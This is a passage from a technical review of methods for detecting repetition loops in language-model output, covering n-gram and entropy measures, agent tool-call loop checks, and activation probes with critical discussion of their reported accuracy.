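The 12-token string contains ten 3-grams, of which four are distinct, so its seq-rep-3 is 0.6. After eight tokens it was 0.33, and after four it was 0. To run the measure during generation, De Negri and colleagues calculate it over a window of recent tokens. The window has to be much longer than the cycle. If a 200-token cycle repeats inside a 256-token window, 200 of the 254 3-grams are distinct and the score is 0.21, compared with 0.80 in a 1,024-token window. In tests on Apertus, the 3-gram version flagged 12% of looping tokens with a 32-token window and 81% with a 2,048-token window, using a threshold that flagged at most 1% of healthy responses.

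The second measure, rep/ℓ, is the share of recent tokens that also occur among the ℓ tokens before them. With ℓ = 4, every token of the example from the fifth onward counts as a repeat, and an average over four tokens climbs from 0 at token 4 to 1 at token 8. With ℓ = 3, no token counts as a repeat, because each one recurs only after four tokens. A longer look-back catches longer cycles, but it also counts more ordinary words, such as "the", as repeats.

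Measuring compressibility avoids the choice of n. A compression program replaces a repeated passage with an instruction to copy it from earlier in the text. Suppose a written-out token takes one unit and a copy instruction takes two. The example then takes four units for the first phrase and two for the rest, so 12 tokens shrink to 6 units, a ratio of 2. Ten copies would also take 6 units, a ratio of 6.7. Small changes matter little if the repeated part is long. For a 20-token list entry that differs only in its opening number, the program writes the number and copies the other 19 tokens. De Negri and colleagues did not include compressibility in their comparison, so its error rates can't be compared with those of the other measures.

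Embedding similarity can connect "let me check again" with "I should verify this once more", which the methods above would miss because the two sentences have no words in common. An encoder model turns each passage into a vector, its embedding, and gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors. The detector then computes the cosine similarity between a new passage and earlier ones. If the two sentences had the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), their similarity would be 0.96. An unrelated sentence with the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.36 with the first. In the repeated string, the similarity reaches 1 as soon as the second copy is complete.

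*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) mentions PUMA, a system that finds redundant reasoning steps with a small encoder and then checks whether it is safe to stop the reasoning early. The check makes sense because useful steps can also resemble each other, as when a proof works through its cases.

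### Measuring the model's confidence

Once a loop is established, the model is almost certain of every token, so a detector can average the entropy or the surprise over recent tokens. Surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. Suppose each token of the example had a probability of 0.25 in the first copy, 0.5 in the second and 0.95 in the third. The average surprise falls from 2 bits to 1 and then to 0.07. De Negri and colleagues convert the average u into a score of 1/(1 + u), which rises from 0.33 to 0.5 and then to 0.93. With a threshold of 0.9 and a four-token window, this detector raises the alarm at token 12, five tokens later than the two-occurrence n-gram rule.

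Ettifouri and colleagues point out a more serious problem, which is that entropy can be low both when a model is making confident progress and when it is stuck in a confident loop. In the data of De Negri and colleagues, many healthy responses reached the top of the entropy score with windows of 64 tokens or fewer. As a result, a threshold that limited false alarms to 1% flagged at most 2% of looping tokens in any of the three models. A 256-token window raised the share flagged to 67% for Apertus and 35% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but it stayed at 2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

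Comparing the surprise with the entropy doesn't solve the problem. Entropy is the expected surprise, so log₂ p + H measures whether a token was more or less likely than expected. Ettifouri and colleagues show that this sum has an expected value of zero whenever the model samples from its own probabilities, whatever the quality of the text. In a loop, the sum is also close to zero at nearly every step. If one token has a probability of 0.999 and the only alternative has 0.001, log₂ p is about −0.001 for the likely token and H is about 0.011, so writing that token gives a sum of about 0.01.

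Their own monitor combines six measurements over 64-token windows. The largest weight, 0.35, goes to a rise in confidence on n-grams the model has already produced, and the share of repeated 6- to 8-grams gets 0.20. Normal scores drift as a response gets longer, so the monitor compares each window with reference windows from a similar position. If 4 of 99 reference windows score at least as high, the estimated probability of such a score is (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. The monitor then accumulates this evidence across windows.

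Ettifouri and colleagues tested the monitor on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, compressed to 4-bit numbers, with two sets of maths problems. For each set, they set the alarm threshold so that just under 5% of healthy development responses exceeded it. The monitor then raised an alarm in 22.6% of responses on MATH-500 and 4.6% on the harder Omni-MATH, where the threshold was four times as high. A version that measured only repetition raised 35 alarms in 500 MATH-500 responses, while the full monitor raised 107. They didn't label individual alarms as right or wrong, so the additional 72 could be false alarms or loops that the repetition-only version missed.

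### Accuracy and delay

De Negri and colleagues compared the detectors directly. They set each detector's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses triggered an alarm, then ran the detector on new responses from all three models. The table gives the share of loops detected and, for detected loops, the median number of tokens from onset to first alarm.

| Detector | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
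|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated n-gram | 99%, 187 tokens | 81%, 156 tokens | 91%, 156 tokens |
| seq-rep-n | 93%, 148 tokens | 99%, 231 tokens | 100%, 192 tokens |
| rep/ℓ | 100%, 230 tokens | 100%, 262 tokens | 100%, 301 tokens |
| Entropy | 100%, 536 tokens | 84%, 964 tokens | 97%, 496 tokens |
| Log-probability | 100%, 400 tokens | 94%, 945 tokens | 98%, 347 tokens |

The text measures work well for stopping loops. The median loop ran for about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens before it hit the length limit, so stopping it after 150 to 300 tokens avoids roughly 90% of the wasted tokens. The entropy detector on Llama raises an alarm only after about a third of the loop has run.

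The delay is inherent in reading only the output. A text rule cannot count repeats until the second cycle begins. Confidence rises only when tokens start to repeat the previous cycle, and the confidence detectors added further delay by averaging it over 256 or 512 tokens. Some alarms came before the loop began, mostly in responses that had been repetitive from the start, but hardly more often than random alarms would have. Trained probes, by contrast, gave early warnings for most loops on two of the three models.

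Even a detector that finds every loop can raise more false alarms than correct ones. On the new responses, false-alarm rates ranged from 1.8% to 6.2%. On Apertus, rep/ℓ found every loop and had a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, but because 3.2% of responses degenerated, only about 41% of its alarms would be correct. On Mistral, where 8.6% of responses degenerated, about 68% would be correct. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because some of the apparent false alarms may be on loops that ended before the length limit.

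### What the Gemma 4 detector misses

The detector that Lazaridis and colleagues built for Gemma 4 has no threshold to calibrate. It uses two rules, one that looks for a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens repeated three times in a row and one that looks for four identical list entries. Together they reached a precision of 0.878 and a recall of 0.818 in the audit of 81 outputs. The human reviewers initially disagreed on 12 outputs, which a third judgment settled.

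All eight missed outputs contained long blocks of repeated enumeration, checking or starting over. Some blocks exceeded the 40-token limit, and others changed slightly each time and never produced four identical entries. Raising the limit would catch more of the exact repeats, but detection would take longer, since three copies of a 200-token block take 600 tokens. The present rule needs between 15 and 120 tokens from the onset. It does not cover endless self-correction in new words.

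Four of the five false alarms came from lines the model wrote to check its own work. Nothing was left of these lines once the detector had stripped their list markers and other structure, and the detector counts four empty lines as identical. The fifth was a long run of separator characters, which the reviewers classed as a different kind of degeneration, so the detector had still flagged a real failure.

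Lazaridis and colleagues also ran the detector from Antidoom, Liquid AI's method for training models not to loop, on the same outputs. It raised one false alarm and found 26 of the 44 repetitive outputs, a precision of 0.963 and a recall of 0.591. Twelve of its 18 misses were soft loops, in which the entries match only after the numbering is removed. Antidoom's detector flagged fewer of these outputs than the Gemma 4 detector did, but it flagged more than twice as many of the responses from Qwen3.5-4B. Nobody labelled the Qwen responses by hand, so it's unclear which count is more accurate. A detector's recall appears to depend on which kinds of loop a model produces.

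The audit also tested the detector only on finished outputs. Applying the verbatim rule after every new token would give healthy text many more chances to match it briefly, for example in the separator row of a wide table. The false-alarm rate during generation could therefore be higher than the audit's 14%.

### Earlier tests in Nougat and Whisper

Some practical systems had loop checks before reasoning models made the problem prominent. Nougat is a 350-million-parameter model that converts images of scientific pages into text with markup. Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues (2023) report that it fell into loops on 1.5% of test pages, and more often on documents unlike its training data. The loops usually followed a mistake, such as a comma in place of a full stop. Exact matching missed some loops, because the model sometimes alternated between two sentences with small changes, or numbered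 its repetitions in a list of references.

Blecher and colleagues instead used the largest logit, or raw token score, at each step. Their test has two steps:

1. At each position, compute the variance of the largest logit over a window of 15 tokens.
2. Compute how much these variances themselves vary from that position to the end of the text.

The variance of a model's logits changes from one window of text to the next in healthy output, but stays nearly constant in a loop. If four successive windows have variances of 2, 9, 4 and 13, the variance of those numbers is 18.5. If they are 3.0, 3.2, 3.1 and 2.9, it is about 0.01. Blecher and colleagues classify a page as repetitive if this variance of variances drops below 6.75 and stays there to the end. During generation, they apply half that threshold to the last 200 tokens, then run the full test once the page is finished. They don't report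 error rates for these thresholds, and a threshold tuned to one model's logits may not suit another's.

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, checks its transcripts with two limits, one on the compression ratio and one on the average log-probability. A low average log-probability suggests that the model was uncertain about the words. A loop of high-probability words would pass that test, but the compression ratio can catch it.

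### Repetition that belongs in the answer

Code, tables and lists repeat for good reasons, and a detector that reads only the output can mistake this repetition for a loop. A long program, for example, calls the same functions many times. Before listing the constellations, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model sometimes went through the alphabet to check that it had left nothing out, ending with "(none)" for W, X, Y and Z. In a set of 48 long runs, the detector of Lazaridis and colleagues flagged eight such responses as soft loops, although each went on to give a complete list of the 88 constellations and stopped normally.

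The detector raises false alarms on these checks because it ignores the changing number at the start of each line, which it has to do to find the Volans list. In a search through candidates, that number shows the progress. "41: no, 42: no, 43: no, 44: no" contains four separate results, but with the numbers removed it looks like four entries of the Volans list.

De Negri and colleagues had to make this distinction when they labelled their data. They had Claude Sonnet 5 label each response with the prompt in view, and suggested that it check whether deleting every occurrence but the first would remove information needed for the task. If it would, the repetition is legitimate, unless the model only appears to be making progress, for instance because it is checking values it has already covered. Repetition that the user asked for is also legitimate, as long as the model stops at the requested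 number. Human reviewers then read 1,017 test responses that Claude had labelled degenerate and overturned 17 of the labels, most of them on enumerations or searches that were still making useful progress.

This test works well, but it requires a reader that understands the task. Running a large model on every few hundred tokens would take far more compute than counting n-grams. De Negri and colleagues used the test only on finished responses that had reached the length limit.

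### Loop checks in coding agents

Coding agents, which edit files and run programs for a user, can get stuck repeating the same tool call. A tool call is a structured request with a name and arguments, such as an instruction to read a certain file, so software can check whether two calls are identical.

Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line coding agent, first checks for identical consecutive tool calls, which takes little compute. koda-core, an independent project that copies this check, gives the threshold as five. The usual cycle of reading a file, editing it and running the tests doesn't trigger the check, because each step is a different call. Gemini CLI also divides the model's text into fixed-size chunks and reports a loop if the same chunk keeps recurring close together.

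In long sessions, Gemini CLI also uses a language model to check whether the agent is stuck. A proposed change would start this check after 40 turns instead of 30 and lengthen the default interval between checks from 3 turns to 10. It would also instruct the model to compare file paths, line numbers and content, and not to count the same operation on many files as a loop. The change is probably meant to reduce false alarms on long but legitimate jobs.

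A rule that looks for consecutive identical calls never catches an agent that alternates between two calls. The coding agent Crush instead checks the last ten steps, and its file *loop_detection.go* raises an alarm if the same tool interaction appears more than five times. This catches an agent that repeats the pattern A, A, B, where each letter stands for one exact interaction. It still misses strict alternation between A and B, because each appears exactly five times in ten steps.

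OpenClaw's *Loop detection* describes two checks in the OpenClaw agent software. The general one, which looks for repeated patterns of calls, is off by default. The other is normally on and starts after the agent has replaced its history with a shorter version (compaction) and tried again. It stops the run if the same tool, arguments and result recur within a set window. Because the result must also match, an agent can repeat a call that returns something new, such as reading a log file that is still growing. The check can still wrongly stop an agent that keeps asking whether a program has finished and gets the same answer each time. Because it requires exact matches, it can also miss an agent that makes no progress but changes one argument slightly on every attempt.

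## Can a model's activations show that a loop is under way?

Text rules have trouble detecting a loop that changes its wording on every pass, but the model's activations may still reveal it. Duan and colleagues used a linear classifier to separate established loops from normal reasoning almost perfectly. Xie, Zhong and colleagues had earlier built a detector of this kind, described in *Word Salad Chopper* (2025), that runs while a reasoning model is writing. They use "word salad" to mean reasoning that uses tokens without adding anything, such as exact repeats, slight variations and endless enumeration of cases.

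### Training a classifier on blank lines

Reasoning models often leave a blank line between steps, and the detector reads one activation vector at each of these lines. To train it, Xie and colleagues had each model answer 1,000 competition-style questions and labelled the responses in four steps:

1. Split the response into passages at the blank lines.
2. Convert each passage to an embedding with a small encoder, and mark it as a repeat if its similarity to one of the previous 100 passages is at least 0.99.
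3. Find the first run of consecutive repeats. The start of this run is the chopping point.
4. Relabel every passage before the chopping point as healthy and every passage from there on as repetitive.

Suppose a response has ten passages, and step 2 marks passages 3, 6, 7, 8 and 10 as repeats. If three repeats in a row are enough to set the chopping point, that point is passage 6. Relabelling then makes passage 3 a healthy example, because the model moved on after that repeat, and passage 9 a repetitive one, although it matches no earlier passage.

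For each passage, Xie and colleagues took the vector of last-layer activations at the blank line that ends it. Through attention, this vector can carry information about the whole passage and the text before it. They used the blank line because it has almost no meaning of its own. At a word such as "Wait", the classifier might have learned to respond to the word instead of the repetition. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the vector has 3,584 numbers, so the classifier has 3,584 weights and a constant. Each model needs its own classifier.

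During generation, the classifier produces a score between 0 and 1 at every blank line. The detector raises an alarm when two consecutive passages of at least ten tokens, or five consecutive shorter ones, score above 0.5. The system then cuts the text and has the model continue from a short prompt. Because the repetitive label starts where the text already repeats, the system detects loops only after they begin.

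### What relabelling does to the accuracy

The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four sets of questions. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, AIME25 contains the 30 AIME problems from 2025, and GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions. The last column shows the share of passages after the chopping point that repeat an earlier passage by the 0.99 criterion.

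| Questions | Temperature | Accuracy | AUROC | Repeats after the chopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 92.7% | 0.986 | 98.3% |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 92.3% | 0.960 | 89.6% |
| AIME25 | 0 | 89.8% | 0.958 | 81.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0 | 93.5% | 0.979 | 95.6% |
| GSM8K | 0.6 | 91.4% | 0.962 | 77.3% |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 88.1% | 0.953 | 21.8% |
| AIME25 | 0.6 | 78.0% | 0.802 | 13.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.6 | 93.8% | 0.970 | 42.8% |

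At temperature 0, relabelling makes little difference because most passages after the chopping point are already repeats. At temperature 0.6, it changes most of the labels on three of the four sets. On AIME25, about 86 of every 100 passages after the chopping point are not repeats by the original labelling criterion. Xie and colleagues don't state whether they relabelled the test responses in the same way as the training responses. If they did, the classifier had to label all 86 as repetitive to be scored as correct on them.

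The relabelling could be correct. A similarity threshold of 0.99 is very strict, so many of the 86 passages may repeat an earlier thought in new words. If so, relabelling corrects the labels and gives the classifier examples of paraphrased repetition to learn from. But the model may equally have left the loop and gone back to useful work, in which case the new labels are wrong and a good classifier would lose accuracy by disagreeing with them. Someone would have to read the passages to find out.

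The MATH-500 result at 0.6 is more puzzling. Only 22% of the later passages are near-exact repeats, yet the AUROC is 0.953, so the classifier must be detecting something else these passages share. That could be the state of being stuck, or it could be position, because relabelled passages always come at the end of a response. In a response of 100 passages with a chopping point at passage 60, a rule that flagged everything after passage 50, regardless of repetition, would be right on 91 of them. Position would predict less well across responses of different lengths, but Xie and colleagues report no control for it.

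The same doubt applies to the paper's example of the score rising as repeats accumulate. The model had calculated 6,270 + 3,737 as 10,007 but got 9,997 when it added step by step, and it kept returning to the discrepancy. A sentence about the wrong result scored almost zero at passage 209. A near-copy scored 0.00004 at passage 255, and a reworded version scored 1.000 at passage 430. By then the model had gone over the problem many more times, but the text was also twice as long.

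In another example, the detector stopped a model that was working through values of k one by one and had reached passage 318. Xie and colleagues count this as endless enumeration. Under the labelling rule of De Negri and colleagues, it would be legitimate as long as each value was new and the search was still useful. Whether the alarm was correct therefore depends on which definition is used.

Accuracy was lower on Qwen3-8B, between 78% and 88%. On AIME25 at temperature 0.6, it was 84%, higher than the 7-billion-parameter model's, so difficult problems alone don't explain the drop in the table.

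Accuracy per passage is also a poor guide to how often a healthy response triggers an alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of healthy passages, independently of each other, a response with 300 long passages has about a 50% chance of containing two wrong flags in a row. Real errors are not independent, and healthy passages may score far below the threshold, as passage 209 did. But the false-alarm rate per response still has to be measured separately.

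### A probe tested for position and wording

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the missing controls in *ROM*, but for a related behavior called overthinking, in which a model has already reached the correct answer but continues to check it or solve the problem again. They asked whether activations change when useful reasoning ends and redundant reasoning begins.

Wang and colleagues used responses that QwQ-32B had written to problems from MATH-500. GPT-4o split each response into attempts at a solution and checked the answers, and the end of the first correct attempt was taken as the boundary. In a blind audit of 100 responses, human readers chose the same attempt as GPT-4o in 90. Wang and colleagues ran the finished text through Qwen3-8B and recorded the activations at layer 32. From 61 responses, they took the last 20 tokens before the boundary and the first 20 after it, which gave 1,220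 tokens of each kind, and trained a linear probe to distinguish them. They always tested the probe on tokens from responses left out of its training data. The probe reached an accuracy of 85.9% and an AUROC of 0.928.

The probe could score highly just by tracking position or wording, because redundant tokens come later in a response and follow phrases such as "the answer is". The controls test for both.

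| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations | 85.9% |
| Position in the response and response length only | 50.3% |
| Activations, with the effect of position removed | 86.4% |
| Activations, with equal numbers of both kinds at similar positions | 86.1% |
| Single tokens and pairs of tokens only | 63.4% |
| Activations, with the effect of this wording removed | 84.6% |
| Activations around a boundary taken from another response | 48.5% |

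To remove the effect of position or wording, Wang and colleagues used a regression to predict the activations from it and trained the probe on what was left. Position did not help the probe, partly because the two groups of tokens are right next to each other by design. Wording helped somewhat but explained little of the probe's success. The regression could remove only what single tokens and pairs of tokens predict, so longer phrases may still have contributed.

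A further control largely addresses the concern that the probe detects only the end of an attempt. Incorrect attempts end in much the same words as correct ones, so a probe that detected only the ending would score both alike. Instead, its average score was 0.80 after correct attempts and 0.36 after incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues also trained a new probe to distinguish the two kinds of ending, using 696 correct and 29 incorrect ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.54 for a classifier given only the wording. In the 11 responses where the model first failed and then succeeded, which hold the problem and style constant, the AUROC was 0.85.

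Sixty-one responses are enough to show that the signal exists, but not to measure it precisely. Tokens from the same response resemble each other, so the 2,440 tokens are not independent tests. If each response counted as a single test, the margin of error around 85.9% would be about 9 percentage points. The gap of more than 20 points between activations and wording is unlikely to be chance, but the differences between 84.6%, 85.9% and 86.4% are too small to be meaningful. One model wrote all the responses, as solutions to one set of maths problems, and one other model processed them. The comparison of endings depends on only 29 incorrect attempts.

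Finding a boundary is also much harder than probing within 20 tokens of a known one. Wang and colleagues' full detector accumulates evidence over the whole response. When they replaced the part that does this with a linear classifier, accuracy on the training tokens fell from 96.1% to 62.5%, and the simpler version rarely raised an alarm. In their training data, 273 of the 284 responses were correct at the first attempt, so a detector could do well by treating every second attempt as redundant. Wang and colleagues countered this by adding constructed examples in which the first attempt was wrong.

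Overthinking and looping are also different failures. In this experiment, all reasoning before the first correct answer counts as useful, even if it is repetitive, so a model that loops forever without finding the answer would never be counted as overthinking. The two overlap when a model finds the answer and then can't stop, as the Phi-4 models did in the tests by Pipis and colleagues. The experiment matters for loop detection mainly because it shows that activations can carry information about the content of the reasoning that simple features of the wording don't.

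### Is the model "self-aware"?

Xie and colleagues found that a linear classifier can tell a reasoning model's looping passages from healthy ones by their activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that researchers first used probes as a diagnostic tool, to find out what information a linear classifier could extract from a model's activations. Finding information there doesn't show that the model uses it, let alone support Xie and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models are "self-aware" when trapped in a loop.

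Activations depend on the text so far, so a model that is only reading a loop could show the same difference. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B processed solutions that QwQ-32B had written. Qwen3-8B's activations still changed at the boundary, although it had not overthought anything itself.

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers must change it and observe what the model does. Lazaridis and colleagues began with a comparison much like that of Xie and colleagues, contrasting activations before a loop with activations inside it and leaving out the 50 tokens on either side of its start. They then edited the model and counted the loops that remained, whereas Xie and colleagues intervened only on the text. Xie and colleagues also observed that models rarely leave a loop on their own, so if the models do use the signal, it doesn't help them much.

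Self-awareness would require more. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a model's description of its own internal state as introspective only if the description is accurate and the state caused it. The model must also have registered the state internally before describing it. A description doesn't count if the model could have inferred it from its earlier output.

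That last criterion makes loops a difficult test case, because a looping model asked whether it is stuck could find the answer by rereading its repeated passages. A better test would use concept injection, in which researchers add a known pattern to the activations and check whether the model reports it. They could add a pattern typical of loops while the model is writing a healthy response, then ask whether it is stuck. A "yes" would be informative, because nothing in the text would suggest it. Xie and colleagues did not run such a test.

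### What a probe adds to a text rule

A detector can use the signal whether or not the model does. But once the repetition is visible in the text, rules that take almost no compute can also detect it, so a probe has to be compared with them. The table shows the share of looping tokens that each detector flagged in De Negri and colleagues' data, with the same 5% limit on false alarms as before.

| Detector | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
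|---|---|---|---|
| rep/ℓ | 91.2% | 86.7% | 91.6% |
| seq-rep-n | 87.6% | 87.2% | 93.5% |
| Repeated n-gram | 77.9% | 60.8% | 75.7% |
| Entropy | 78.7% | 36.4% | 82.0% |
| Linear probe | 86.5% | 63.5% | 57.2% |
| Linear probe with adapted layers | 96.6% | 94.5% | 86.2% |

The plain probe flagged less of the loop than rep/ℓ or seq-rep-n on every model, although it raised at least one alarm on almost every loop. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage because De Negri and colleagues trained it to respond from 256 tokens before the onset. On Apertus, the best probes they trained only to detect loops flagged 92% to 93% of looping tokens, slightly more than rep/ℓ. The adapted version, which adds small trainable components to the layers below the probe, did better on two models. The system must run those layers a second time because the model that writes the text has to stay unchanged.

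A probe's main advantage over text rules should be in detecting paraphrased loops. In the addition example, Xie and colleagues' detector gave its highest score to a reworded sentence. The size of this advantage is unclear. De Negri and colleagues did not report separate results for paraphrased loops. Xie and colleagues did not test any text rules against their classifier because they considered such rules unsuitable for reasoning that rarely repeats word for word.

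Embedding similarity can also find paraphrases, but it takes more computation. The encoder has to process every new passage, and comparing all pairs among 400 passages takes 79,800 comparisons. The probe uses activations the model has already computed. On the 7-billion-parameter model, one prediction took about 5 milliseconds and one new token about 39. With 32 tokens per passage, the probe would add about 0.4% to the running time, or practically nothing if it ran in parallel. The difference in computation is smaller than the number of comparisons suggests, because a system can store the earlier embeddings. If it also compared each passage with only the previous 100, as Xie and colleagues did for their labels, the work per passage would stop growing.

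The classifier also runs after every passage, so two flagged passages of average length take only about 64 tokens, whereas the seq-rep-n and rep/ℓ rules in the table use windows of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. But the classifier runs only at blank lines, and a loop of digits in a long division may never produce one, though an n-gram rule would still catch the loop.

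## Can a loop be predicted before it begins?

Before a reasoning model starts to repeat whole sentences, it often doubts its work and starts over. Duan and colleagues treat this behaviour as a warning sign. They ran the linear classifier that recognises established loops on the sentences before the repetition and looked for a rise in its score.

### Adding up weak evidence

The classifier takes one vector per sentence, the average of the last layer's activations over that sentence. It distinguished sentences that were already repeating from normal reasoning with an AUROC between 0.994 and 1.000 on twelve reasoning models. Sentences leading up to a loop are harder to classify because they belong to neither group. Duan and colleagues found that the score rose sharply just before the repetition began, but not during normal reasoning. They limited the prediction to statement loops because a correct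 calculation can also repeat digits.

One high score means little, because healthy reasoning contains sentences of doubt too. The detector therefore accumulates the scores with CUSUM, a running sum that statisticians use to detect lasting changes in a noisy series:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here xᵢ is the classifier's score for sentence i, and r is the average score in healthy responses. A score is positive if the sentence looks more like a loop than like normal reasoning. Scores above r raise the sum and scores below r lower it, but never below zero. Under the persistence rule, the detector raises an alarm once the sum has stayed above a threshold h for p sentences in a row.

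The table works through five invented scores with r = −2.

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 |

With h = 2 and p = 2, the alarm comes at sentence 5. The small rise at sentence 2 is gone by sentence 3, and at sentence 4 the sum has been above the threshold for only one sentence. The method can also catch a slower change. Four sentences that each score −1 would raise the sum from 0 to 4 and trigger an alarm, although the classifier would classify each one as healthy on its own.

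Duan and colleagues tested the detector on LoopBench with greedy decoding and set p to 3, 4 or 5, depending on the model. They used the eight models that produced at least 50 looping responses, and added at least 50 healthy responses for each. The table shows how many loops triggered an alarm before the repetition began and how many healthy responses triggered one. The lead is an average over the loops with an early alarm.

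| Model | Early alarms | False alarms | Average lead, tokens | Early / false alarms without the persistence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 1,664 | 82% / 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76% | 34% | 1,872 | 82% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76% | 28% | 1,865 | 84% / 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | 30% | 1,306 | 78% / 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 1,815 | 72% / 52% |
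| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 32% | 1,751 | 82% / 48% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 1,421 | 84% / 62% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72% | 26% | 1,456 | 86% / 58% |

The gap between the two rates suggests that the classifier picks up something before the repetition starts. With about 50 loops per model, the margin of error on each rate is roughly 12 percentage points, so the differences between models mean little. A system that acted on these alarms would interrupt between a quarter and a third of healthy responses, so it is hard to accept Duan and colleagues' description of the false-alarm rates as low. Loops are also much rarer in ordinary use than in a balanced test, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

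False alarms are also more frequent than expected from the calibration. Duan and colleagues set aside 50 healthy responses per model and put the threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the largest sum among them. A new healthy response of the same kind should exceed that largest sum about 2% of the time (1 in 51), and the threshold even less often. The actual rates are more than ten times as high, so the healthy test responses probably differed from the calibration ones. Length could be part of the reason. Because r is the average healthy score, the differences x − r average zero in healthy text, and nothing systematically pulls the sum back down. A longer healthy response is therefore likely to reach a higher sum.

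The detector's lead time is measured to the first verbatim repetition, but in the same study the reasoning began to repeat in meaning before it repeated in wording. An alarm 1,500 tokens before the first repeated sentence may therefore come when the model is already in a reasoning loop. In that case the detector would be detecting the loop rather than predicting it. That would still be useful, because a rule that counts repeated text would find none at that stage.

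### Forecasts from the first 300 tokens

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, tried to predict much earlier, when the model had barely started, whether it would finish its reasoning. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, with greedy decoding and a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished on 124 problems and got 90% of those right. It ran out of tokens on the other 76, and only 7% of those answers were right.

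A slow but sensible attempt can also run out of tokens, and it gets the same label as a loop. Still, many of the 76 were probably loops, since Pipis and colleagues found that both a smaller and a larger model from the same family looped frequently on AIME problems at low temperature.

Oladri and colleagues recorded the activations of one middle layer at nine points between token 50 and token 300, and trained a separate linear probe for each point. For comparison, they trained classifiers on seven features of the output: four entropy statistics, the shares of repeated two-token and three-token sequences, and the token count. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.62, and the classifiers' from 0.53 to 0.60. The probes scored higher at eight of the nine points, by 0.035 on average, and their largest lead was at token 50 (0.615 against 0.541). When the researchers tested all 28 layers at token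 150, layer 20 had the highest AUROC, 0.608.

All nine comparisons use the same 200 responses, so eight out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds. Oladri and colleagues accounted for this with a permutation test, which randomly swaps the labels "probe" and "output features" and checks how often chance alone produces an average advantage this large. This happened 6.3% of the time, slightly too often to meet the usual 5% standard for significance.

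The AUROCs are slightly inflated. Whenever a value fell below 0.5, Oladri and colleagues replaced it with 1 minus that value, so a probe that did worse than guessing counted as better. They tested each probe on five groups of about 40 problems. A useless probe would average about 0.58 if they made this replacement in every group, or about 0.53 if they made it only once, on the average of the groups. A score of 0.61 is less impressive against either figure than against 0.5.

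The probe may also have picked up how hard the problem was. AIME problems get harder from number 1 to number 15. In an earlier run on the same 200 problems, 41 of the 87 unfinished responses were to problems 11 to 15, compared with 18 of the 113 finished ones. A rule based only on whether the problem was one of the last five would have had an AUROC of about 0.66, higher than any of the probes. Oladri and colleagues stress that problem number explains less than 19% of the variation in whether a response finishes, but their probes also explain little of it. A probe that detects difficulty is using information about the question, not the state of the reasoning, to make its prediction.

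The accuracy of any forecast from token 50 may be limited. The earlier run used the same settings, including greedy decoding, but the model finished 113 responses instead of 124, so at least 11 problems had different outcomes in two runs that should have been identical. Small rounding differences can cause this by changing which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. If that happened here, the outcome for some problems isn't settled when the response begins.

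An AUROC of 0.61 is too low to act on. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly stopped 10% of the responses that would have finished would catch only about 19% of those that would not. Among these 200 problems, it would stop 14 responses that would not have finished and 12 that would have finished, most of them with the right answer.

### A test built around the onset

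De Negri and colleagues designed their PREWARN protocol to measure early warning directly. They used three ordinary instruction-following models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times at temperature 0.7. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and medical reasoning, and were not chosen to provoke loops. The researchers kept all ten responses to a prompt in the same data split, so no probe was tested on a prompt it had been trained on.

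The main test used 365 prompts of the same kinds as in training. Loops occurred in 116 responses from Apertus, 284 from Llama and 315 from Mistral. The human reviewers who checked Claude Sonnet 5's labels also checked where it had marked the start of each loop. They kept its position in 74% of the loops from Apertus, 92% from Llama and 87% from Mistral, and corrected the rest.

These corrections matter because a label that puts the onset too late can make an alarm raised after the loop began look like an early warning. On Apertus, Claude had placed ten onsets 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the reviewers did. The training and validation data still have Claude's uncorrected labels. Only one reviewer read each test response, so the study can't measure how often two reviewers would agree.

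The thresholds again allow alarms on at most 5% of the healthy validation responses, a limit called the false-alarm budget. De Negri and colleagues measured early warning in three ways:

- The early-warning rate is the share of detected loops for which the first alarm came before the onset.
- Warning coverage is the share of flagged tokens among the last 256 before the onset.
- The lead is the median number of tokens between the first alarm and the onset, across all detected loops.

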